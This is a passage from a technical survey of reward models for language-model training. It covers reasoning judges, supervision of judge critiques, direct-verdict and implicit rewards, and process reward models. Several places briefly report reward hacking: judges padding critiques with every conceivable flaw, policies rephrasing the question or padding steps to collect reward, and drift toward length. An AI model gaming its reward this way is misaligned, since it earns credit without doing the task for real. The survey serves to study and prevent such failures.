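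*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge's reasoning more structure. The judge first decides whether the request is a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric, explains its choice of criteria, and grades both responses by the rubric. Training started with imitation of about 8,700 examples of such reasoning from stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, followed by reinforcement learning (GRPO). On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored 85.8 when prompted as a judge. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5. Adding rubrics and task classification raised it to 90.8, and adding the initial imitation stage raised it to 91.4.

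Both papers include a comparison that changes little except the reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a direct-verdict judge from the same base model on the same data. It averaged 77.4 over three benchmarks, against 81.2 for the reasoning judge. The gap was only half a point on RewardBench, but 3.7 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a judge, and 7.1 on RMB. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the results on RewardBench depended heavily on the kind of task:

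| RewardBench category | Direct verdict, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | Direct verdict, 32B | Reasoning, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Almost all the benefit is in the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. On hard chat comparisons, the larger judge scores four points lower with reasoning than without. This is the opposite of what one would expect if generative models were especially suited to tasks with no checkable answer. The large gain on RMB in the other paper fits that claim, so the two experiments conflict on where reasoning helps. Their judges differ in more than one way; for example, RM-R1 writes rubrics for chat tasks.

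The 32B Reward Reasoning Model does far better than DeepSeek-GRM on questions with checkable answers. On three sets of such questions, it distinguished a correct answer from an incorrect one 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes. In best-of-32 selection on the same sets, it found a correct answer for 77.4 percent of questions, compared with 55.8 percent for a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from the first Skywork series. Part of this advantage comes from the base model, because a judge that can solve a problem needs little sense of what good answers look like. The model's strength is also narrow, since on RewardBench 2 it scores more than ten points below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

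Chen, Li and colleagues trained and tested judges with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgement, and accuracy rose as the limit allowed longer reasoning. If a policy writes short chat replies, a judgement near the upper limit would be many times longer than the reply it assesses.

### What voting adds

Majority voting can reduce errors that vary from one judgement to the next. Suppose a judge picks the better of two responses in 70 percent of its runs. If the runs are independent, a majority vote over five runs is right 84 percent of the time. But if the judge is right in only 30 percent of runs on another pair, the vote is right 16 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps overall only if the judge is right in more than half of its runs on most of the pairs where its verdict varies.

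In practice, voting brings moderate gains. In Mahan's experiments, 32 votes added between 1.6 and 4.9 points. For the Reward Reasoning Model, 16 votes added 2.6 points on RewardBench at 7B and 0.7 at 32B. For DeepSeek-GRM, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. A single judgement sampled with some randomness averaged 67.9, and 32 votes raised this to 71.0, but a single judgement scored 69.9 when the judge always chose the most probable next token. About two thirds of the apparent gain therefore only made up for the randomness that voting requires.

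DeepSeek-GRM got most of the benefit of voting from the first eight votes, which brought its score to 70.6. The next 24 added 0.4 points. Filtering worked better, reaching 72.0 with eight filtered judgements. The extra computation matters more in training than in benchmark tests. If the judge scored responses one at a time, a GRPO group of eight responses with 32 judgements each would require 256 written judgements for one prompt.

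### Correct verdicts for wrong reasons

Chen, Li and colleagues illustrate RM-R1's judgement with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first response only lists symptoms, while the second explains the disease and a shorter list of symptoms. RM-R1 gives accuracy the highest weight and correctly picks the second. Its written reasoning faults the first response for including vision loss as an atypical symptom, although retinal damage is a well-known complication of the disease. In training, this judgement would still earn the full reward, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

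Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that training is unusually likely to reward faulty reasoning when the task is judging. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so faulty reasoning often reaches the right one, whereas it rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem, which has many possible answers. GRPO gives faulty reasoning that reaches the right verdict the same advantage as sound reasoning, so training reinforces both equally.

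To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. A language model compared each judge's critique with the human one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct verdict, its critique failed this comparison 26 percent of the time. The figure was 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, the corresponding mismatch between answer and reasoning was very rare.

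These percentages probably include some sound critiques, because a judge may notice a real flaw that the human annotator did not mention. The team checked its method on 49 hand-labelled critiques, and the version with Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 92 percent of them. This supports the general finding, but 49 examples are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Models were much less accurate when asked directly whether a critique was sound, without a human critique for comparison: Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-5 mini 49 percent.

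The reasons behind a judge's verdicts matter, even though only the final number reaches the policy, because training can move the policy away from the kind of responses on which the judge was accurate. For example, a judge may have learned to favor the longer response and write a plausible critique afterwards. Its verdicts will be right only while longer responses tend to be better, and training will push the policy toward length whether or not quality improves.

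### Supervising the reasoning

Several groups have responded by making the judge's reward depend on its reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) has the simplest rule. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and a second model accepts its reasoning, and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess earns nothing.

Wang and colleagues use the human critiques in the judge's reward. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points sufficiently match those in the human critique. A wrong verdict receives nothing, however good the critique. The match depends on both how many of the human's points the judge found and how many of the judge's points the human shared. Rewarding only the first tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a judge can raise it by listing every conceivable flaw. Few datasets contain human critiques, so a scalar model predicts the bonus for pairs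 without them. The team keeps updating this model during training because its accuracy otherwise declines as the judge's writing changes.

Two papers from November 2026 introduce methods that supervise more detailed steps. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, a judge that writes a rubric, decides which response is better on each criterion, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model, the probe, compares the two responses on one criterion at a time. It doesn't see the rest of the rubric or the judge's overall verdict, so neither can influence its decision. Training rewards the judge for agreeing with the probe on each criterion and for reaching the correct final verdict. Training also uses good reference rubrics. It reinforces the tokens in the judge's text that would be more probable if the reference rubric were in the prompt,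 so the judge learns to write similar rubrics without seeing one.

In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the differences between the two responses. It sets aside those that don't matter, such as length or decorative formatting, and builds its rubric from the rest. The reward is the verdict score, 1 if correct and 0 if not, multiplied by the degree to which the listed differences and criteria match reference evidence. If the evidence has four points and the judge fully matches two of them, a correct verdict earns 0.5. Each claim can match only one point, and claims beyond the number of reference points don't count. Without the limit on the number of claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. The graded reward also helps GRPO, because judgements in a group can earn different rewards even when all their verdicts are correct.

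Both papers tracked the reasoning during training, using pairs from HelpSteer3. The first column of figures is for judges trained only to imitate examples, and the other two are for judges after reinforcement learning.

| Measure (percent) | Imitation only | Reward for verdict | Reward for verdict and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM: correct final verdicts | 72.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| STEP-GRM: correct verdicts on single criteria | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |
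| RightDiff: correct final verdicts | 74.5 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| RightDiff: correct verdicts without matching evidence | 10.8 | 22.5 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the verdicts slightly better and the reasoning worse. For RightDiff, it also lowered the RM-Bench score from 73.5 to 71.8, while the full method raised it to 76.1. This drop would be expected if the judge had learned to rely on superficial cues, because RM-Bench is designed to make such cues misleading. The measures of reasoning are less independent than the verdict scores. Qwen models prepared both the training examples and the reference evaluations, so a judge may score well on reasoning partly by adopting how Qwen analyses comparisons.

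A judge's effect on the policy it trains is the more important test, and only Wang and colleagues ran it with online reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by GRPO for 100 steps with each of two judges, one trained with rewards for its verdicts alone and the other with rewards for its critiques as well. Four language models then compared the two policies' responses on Arena-Hard 2.0, a set of demanding prompts. On average, the policy from the critique-trained judge won 52 percent of comparisons and lost 39 percent. Its responses were also shorter, so the graders' known preference for length does not explain the result. The margin ranged from 5.5 points with Qwen3-Max as grader to 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro.

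The November papers tested their judges with DPO, which trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs and so never exposes the judge to a changing policy. A Qwen2.5 7B model averaged 40.3 on three chat measures before training and 47.1 after training on pairs labelled by a scalar Skywork model. It averaged 48.8 when STEP-GRM labelled the pairs and 48.7 when RightDiff did. Neither comparison includes a judge trained only on verdicts, so the small lead over the scalar model cannot be attributed to supervising the judge's reasoning.

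Supervised reasoning has not made small judges better than small scalar models at ranking. Across seven benchmarks, Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6 without the critique reward and 63.4 with it (the paper prints 64.8, which does not match its seven scores). An 8-billion-parameter scalar Skywork model from 2024 averaged 68.7. At 32 billion parameters, the critique-trained judge averaged 73.0, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8. But on RewardBench 2, one of the seven benchmarks, that scalar model scored higher than the judge, 80.7 to 78.7. Skywork-Reward-V2, which is not in the comparison, had scored 84.1 with a quarter of the judge's parameters.

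## Borderline cases between the two kinds

Researchers agree that a Bradley-Terry model with a scalar head is discriminative, and that a judge that writes out its reasoning is generative. They disagree about models in between, such as a language model that outputs only "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, classify reward models by architecture and training. By their definition such a model is generative, because it keeps the language model's output layer and learns to predict a label token. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, classify by what the model writes. They call the xVerify models, which compare an answer with a reference answer, discriminative because these models give a verdict without reasoning. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) separates scalar rewards from written critiques. It describes Zhang's GenRM as generative but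 notes that the model's probability of "Yes" serves as a scalar reward.

These definitions use three different properties, which do not always go together:

| Reward model | Separate scoring head | Learns by next-token prediction | Writes text before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | Yes | No | No |
| Judge that outputs "Yes" or "No" | No | Yes | No |
| GRAM | No | Yes | No |
| CLoud | Yes | Partly | Yes |
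| Implicit reward of a preference-trained policy | No | No | No |
| Reasoning judge | No | Partly | Yes |

Even ordinary reasoning judges are hard to classify by their training objective. RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model were trained largely with GRPO, which rewards correct verdicts and provides no target text for the judge to predict.

### Judges that output only a verdict

A direct-verdict judge is closer to a scalar model than its training suggests. The output layer of a language model has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Let $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ be the rows for the two verdicts, and $h$ the hidden state at the end of the judge's prompt. Then

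$$\log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})^\top h$$

When a reward model judges an answer by predicting a single verdict token, such as "Yes" or "No", the difference between the two tokens' logits is the output of a linear head on the final hidden state. The head's weights are the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output embedding matrix. If the other tokens have negligible probability, the next-token prediction loss on the verdict is also the same as the cross-entropy loss for classifying answers as right or wrong. The objective therefore trains a classifier, although it is called generative.

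A new scalar head usually has random weights and gives meaningless scores until someone trains it. The output-layer rows for "Yes" and "No" already have meaning from pretraining, so a language model can act as a judge without further training, and a developer can change the grading criteria by editing the prompt. This difference matters less after training, and Zhang's direct "Yes" score performed little or no better than a discriminative verifier.

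Direct verdicts can be enough when the judge has a reference answer. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on mathematics answers that a rule-based program had not accepted. The smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted 62 percent of the correct answers, and 79 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. A reasoning verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, which the team had trained, also accepted 62 percent of the correct answers, and 73 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. The two verifiers had different base models and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

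The choice of label can change how readers interpret a result. Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers for training because xVerify proved harder to fool, but their evidence concerns language models that answer without reasoning, and they tested no model with a scalar head.

### GRAM: a preference token and a ranking loss

GRAM reads a prompt and two responses and predicts "A" if the first response is better or "B" if the second is. Its training uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct token to $1-\epsilon$ instead of 1 and gives the remaining $\epsilon$ to the wrong token. Let $d$ be the difference between the network's raw outputs for "A" and "B", and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ the resulting probability of "A". When the first response is better, the loss is

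$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log \sigma(d) - \epsilon \log \sigma(-d) = -\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

The two forms are equal because $\log \sigma(-d) = \log \sigma(d) - d$. The term $-\log\sigma(d)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss with $d$ as the score gap, and $\epsilon d$ penalizes large gaps. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative and discriminative training both teach a model to rank pairs. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so their loss is lowest at $d = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, where the model is 90 percent confident, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as $d$ grows.

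The algebra is correct, but it does not make GRAM a Bradley-Terry model. In a Bradley-Terry model, $d$ is the difference between two scores, each of which depends on one response alone. GRAM computes $d$ from a text that contains both responses, so it could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also cannot score a single response by itself. To score a rollout, the system has a language model write a second response, presents the two to GRAM in both orders, and averages the probabilities that GRAM gives to the rollout being better. The derivation requires the output to be a choice between two tokens, so it does not extend to a judge that writes reasoning first.

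Wang and colleagues also add a pretraining stage without preference labels, in which the model learns to write two different responses to a prompt, one after the other. The idea is that a model that has learned what responses look like needs fewer labels to learn which are better. For this stage, the team used 400,000 pairs from the preference dataset Unified-Feedback and ignored the labels. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs from that dataset and on RewardBench, for models based on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

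| Reward model | Unseen pairs, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | Unseen pairs, 3B | RewardBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 69.3 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Direct-verdict judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| With label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| With label smoothing and pretraining (GRAM) | 70.4 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 83.6 |

Pretraining added more than four points on RewardBench at both sizes, while label smoothing by itself added less than one. Pretraining also helped when labels were scarce. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, pretraining on 100,000 general response pairs raised accuracy from 56.5 to 71.6 percent. Accuracy was still 67.4 percent when the pretraining data excluded everything related to summarization, and it was 74.7 percent when the data contained only summaries.

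The data was small and unusually clean by pretraining standards, since it came from a dataset that others had built for training reward models. POLAR, a scalar model, also gained from pretraining without human preference labels, so the benefit is not specific to generative models.

In the table, the direct-verdict judge also scores about six points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, although neither writes any reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting a label from a long text with two responses is harder, which discourages overfitting. But part of the lead they credit to generative modelling may come from judging both responses together, since the pairwise scalar model PairRM also beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench in the DeepSeek-GRM experiments.

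### CLoud: a written critique and a scalar head

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes CLoud, a reward model with both generative and discriminative outputs. CLoud keeps the language model's output layer and adds a scalar head. It first writes a critique of a response. The scalar head then computes a score from the hidden state, which by then reflects the prompt, the response and the critique.

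Training starts with imitation of critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. CLoud then writes its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replace the larger model's. The last stage trains the whole network on the new critiques with a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

The critique term is ordinary next-token prediction, and it keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the critique and scoring terms.

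On RewardBench, CLoud was 4.65 points more accurate at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points more accurate at 70 billion than a standard scalar model trained from the same base on the same preferences. In best-of-16 selection on Arena-Hard, its win rate was 1.84 and 0.89 points higher, respectively. Some of the gain may come from knowledge in the 405B model's critiques, which the standard model was not trained on.

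When Ankner and colleagues trained the scalar head on the larger model's critiques instead of replacing them, accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B, more than the entire gain over the standard model, and by 3.03 at 70B. A head trained on expert critiques evidently does poorly with the weaker ones it receives in use. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a similar pair of heads for models that handle images as well as text. Its critiques come from human annotations, which had to be expanded because the original short notes brought little improvement as training targets.

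CLoud can also average its scores over several critiques. Averaging up to 16 critiques improved accuracy only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model, and did not improve best-of-N selection. Within reasoning tasks, the 8B model improved consistently only on responses of one or two sentences.

### The reward implied by a trained policy

A policy trained with DPO can itself serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is

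$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response scores high if training made it more likely. The calculation uses a language model's ordinary output probabilities, yet the model writes no judgement and learns from the Bradley-Terry loss. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the ratio can also provide a value for each token.

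Several groups had found that implicit rewards rank new responses less accurately than scalar heads do. One proposed explanation was that the policy must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, and writing is often harder. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that the policy can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. The reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the starting model's. If the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, tripling that probability adds $\beta \ln 3$ to the reward, but the model still almost never writes the answer. They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, a small model's implicit reward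 distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly better than a scalar head, but the model wrote no valid routes.

Razin and colleagues' own explanation comes from how one training step changes the reward for other responses. If only the scalar head's weights change, a step on a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ changes the score of another response by

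$$\Delta r = \eta\,(1-P)\; h^\top (h_c - h_r)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the correct preference, and $h_c$, $h_r$ and $h$ are the hidden states of the chosen response, the rejected response and any other response. Hidden states partly encode meaning, so the score rises for responses that mean something similar to the chosen one, even if they use different words. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words. Making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "certainly" in the same position, so the reward for "certainly" can fall even though the two answers are equivalent.

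Razin and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in a simple experiment. They trained all the weights of reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", to answers that disagree. Scalar heads and implicit rewards were both perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the scalar heads remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only 2 percent of the time, far below chance.

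The team then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. It also tested a judge that uses its probability of answering "Yes" as the score, without reasoning first. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | "Yes" probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Unseen chat pairs | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
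| Chat | Chat pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Unseen pairs | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards were weak on familiar subjects in unfamiliar wording. On new subjects, they did about as well as scalar heads or better, and after chat training they led by ten points on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain that lead. The training sets had only 1,000 or 2,000 pairs, so the results may differ for reward models trained on millions.

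The "Yes" judge behaved much more like the scalar head than like the implicit reward, although it uses the same output layer as the implicit reward. The judge uses that layer to predict a verdict after the whole response, whereas the implicit reward adds up the probabilities of the words in the response. The lack of a separate scoring head therefore does not explain why implicit rewards are weak.

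### Which property matters for what

The compute needed to score a response depends mainly on whether the model generates text first. Scoring with a scalar head or a "Yes" probability takes one forward pass. An implicit reward takes one pass through each of two models, and GRAM takes two passes and also needs a comparison response. CLoud has the same kind of head as a Bradley-Terry model, but it has to generate a critique for every response. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a reasoning verifier with 1.5 billion parameters lengthened training by 25.7 percent, even though it checked only the answers that the rule-based program had rejected.

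A model that writes a critique before scoring can also use more computation to improve the score, by sampling several critiques, though CLoud shows that the benefit can be small. A direct-verdict judge, like a scalar model, gains nothing from repeated runs unless the prompt changes, for example by reversing the order of the responses.

The head and the loss determine the kind of score a reward model produces. CLoud's scores have no fixed range, and their zero point can differ between prompts, as with any Bradley-Terry model. A "Yes" probability lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means even odds. GRAM's scores have the same range but depend on the comparison response, so a weak comparison response gives every rollout a high score. Adding reasoning does not have to change the form of the score. GenRM still uses the "Yes" probability, and CLoud still uses a scalar head.

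From here on, "discriminative" refers to models that output a score without writing anything, usually through a scalar head, and "generative" refers to language models that write out a judgement. Language models that output only a verdict, including xVerify and GRAM, are still called "direct-verdict judges" because they have a generative model's output layer but take about as much compute to run as a discriminative model. CLoud counts as a reasoning judge with a scalar head.

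## Scoring turns, steps and tokens

A discriminative reward model's scalar head can read the hidden state at any token, so one forward pass can produce a score at the end of every turn, at every line break, or at every token. Each score depends only on the prompt and the text so far, so a score before the last token assesses an unfinished response. Pan and colleagues describe these options in one notation, which gives every token $t$ a reward $r_t$. An outcome reward is zero except at the last token, step rewards can be nonzero at the token that ends each step, and token rewards can be nonzero anywhere. A model that scores steps is called a process reward model, though many papers also use the name for models that score tokens or turns.

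Dense scores take more preparation than a single outcome score. The output has to be split into parts, the reward model needs labels to learn to score them, and it must be possible to judge a part before the response is finished.

### What a partial score can mean

A score partway through a response can mean that the latest step is correct, that success is likely from this point, or that the latest step raised the chance of success. Suppose a policy tries to solve a problem in three steps, and its estimated chance of reaching the right answer starts at 0.5. Step 1 sets up the right equation, which raises the estimate to 0.75. Step 2 contains an arithmetic slip. The estimate falls to 0.25 but not to zero, because the policy sometimes notices its slips. Step 3 states the wrong answer, which leaves no chance. If $v_k$ is the estimate after step $k$, the credit for that step is

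$$c_k = v_k - v_{k-1}$$

The credits are +0.25, −0.5 and −0.25. They add up to −0.5, the total change from 0.5 to 0, because the intermediate estimates cancel. The table compares the credits with the other possible scores.

| What each step receives | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward of 0, minus a baseline of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correctness of the step | 1 | 0 | Unclear |
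| Chance of success after the step | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Change in the chance of success | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The outcome reward gives every token the same penalty, so training makes both the good equation and the slip less likely. The credits make the equation more likely and put the largest penalty on the slip. Correctness labels also separate the first two steps, but step 3 is hard to label because it may follow correctly from a wrong number. The chance of success is a poor reward by itself, because step 2 would earn 0.25 even though it contains the slip, and a policy could collect more reward by writing more steps.

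The result also depends on how the training algorithm uses the credits. Many algorithms add up the rewards from each token onward, since an early choice can affect everything after it. Here the sums for the three steps would be −0.5, −0.75 and −0.25, so the good equation would get a penalty again. Each sum equals the final result minus the estimate before the step, so the estimates act only as baselines. To keep the positive credit for step 1, training has to use each credit directly as the advantage. This reduces noise if the estimates are accurate, but any error in them also becomes an error in the update.

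### Human marks on steps

The first large set of step labels came from people. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired annotators for *Let's Verify Step by Step* to mark each step of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if the case was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The team had first trained the solution-writing model to put each step on its own line so that the steps were easy to separate. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

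The reward model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, predicts a verdict token after the last token of each step, so it resembles a direct-verdict judge. It needs only one forward pass to score all the steps. A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

Training used the marks only up to the first wrong step. This made step labels easy to compare with outcome labels, because both carry the same information for a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. It also avoided having to decide how to mark steps that build on an error. Because marks were expensive, the team mainly showed annotators solutions that the current reward model scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. In a smaller simulation, this selection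 made labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

In Lightman and colleagues' best-of-N tests, the process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out MATH problems, more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, against 63.8 for the outcome reward model and 61.3 for the vote. Because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, the team also trained small models on identical ones, using the large process reward model instead of annotators to label the solutions. The small models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The team did no reinforcement learning, so these results apply only to selection.

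Human step labels are too expensive for most projects, but a proof checker can sometimes supply the labels instead. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from the formal proof system Lean to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

### Labels from sampled continuations

A cheaper substitute is to finish the solution many times and count the successes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A language model called the completer takes the solution up to that step and writes $N$ continuations, and a program checks their final answers. If $m$ of them are right, the step gets one of two labels:

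$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{m}{N}$$

The team used eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems. It then trained the reward model on the hard labels with a cross-entropy loss, applied at the end of each step instead of once per response.

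These labels depend on the completer as well as the step. If the completer recovers from a bad step in 10 percent of its attempts, at least one of eight continuations will be right 57 percent of the time, so the bad step will usually count as good. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a weak completer may fail after a sound step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) make both criticisms in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 extra rollouts, and by their count, collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

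Spot checks suggest that the labels can still be fairly accurate. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a process reward model for writing software tests, labeling each step by comparing the success rates before and after it. The researchers inspected 450 labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10 percent.

Wang, Li and colleagues also used their reward model in reinforcement learning. They trained two policies with PPO, either with a reward at the end of each step or with a single reward from an outcome reward model. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

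| Policy | Test | Before PPO | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards beat the outcome reward by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The outcome reward was also a learned model's estimate. Because the problems had known answers, the most obvious baseline was a reward from a program that checks them, but the table doesn't include one.

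If an algorithm adds up step scores, a few steps that the reward model overrates can outweigh a mistake. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE, which reweights the scores so that the lowest-scoring step dominates. The policy then gains little by padding a flawed solution with high-scoring steps.

### Progress under another policy

Sampled continuations yield a chance of success, and subtracting the chance before the step turns it into a credit like those in the worked example. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, ask which policy should write the continuations. They call it the prover, $\mu$. If $Q^\mu(s_h, a_h)$ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly after step $a_h$, given the earlier text $s_h$, then the progress made by the step is

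$$A^\mu(s_h, a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h, a_h) - Q^\mu(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Training multiplies the gradient for each step by $Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h, a_h)$, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained. The first term comes from the ordinary outcome reward, and $\alpha$ weights the second term, which measures progress.

If the prover is the policy itself, the obvious choice, rewarding progress only scales the expected update. The chance of success before a step does not depend on the step, so subtracting it as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Adding $\alpha A^\pi$ therefore multiplies the expected update by $1+\alpha$, much like raising the learning rate. Good estimates of progress could still reduce noise, as a critic's do.

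A very capable prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem from almost anywhere, so no step changes its chances much. Using the prover's chance of success as the reward, without subtracting its chance before the step, is worse. A step that only restates the question then still gets a high score, and Setlur and colleagues found that policies trained on such rewards did nothing but rephrase the question.

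Useful provers lie in between. One way to build such a prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt works. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. For $K = 4$, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the credit roughly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.42. For $K = 32$, the chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, and the credit shrinks to 0.03. In search experiments with Google's Gemma 2B model, $K = 4$ worked better than 2 or 32. The steps that help the prover must also broadly be the ones that help the policy, or the prover's credits will conflict with the outcome reward.

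For reinforcement learning, the team trained a reward model to predict a prover's chance of success, using sampled solutions with extra continuations from intermediate steps. Policies based on Gemma 2B and 9B then improved on MATH by 11 and 15 percent over their starting points, which was over 7 percent more than with an outcome reward model alone. They matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many iterations, not counting the rollouts that produced the reward model's training data. The original 2B model was the better of the two provers tested for both policies, even though the policies overtook it within a few updates.

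Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration. When a solution fails, an outcome reward makes every step in it less likely, while a reward for progress can still reinforce promising early steps. The policy trained on progress solved many problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and it solved considerably more of them than the policy trained on outcome rewards.

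### Token rewards from a probability ratio

Text comes already divided into tokens, but labels for them are another matter. No annotator could mark every word, and sampling continuations after each one would cost far more than doing so after each step. Yuan and colleagues avoid token labels by training a reward model on whole responses, in such a form that a value for each token falls out of the arithmetic. They use the implicit reward, the log-probability ratio between a trained language model $\pi_\theta$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $q_t$ be that ratio for the first $t$ tokens of a response $y$:

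$$q_t = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

At the end of the response, $q_t$ equals the full reward $r(y)$. To see what it means earlier, consider all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text, and average $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over them. This quantity is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. The ratio for the first $t$ tokens is the same for every ending, so it can go in front:

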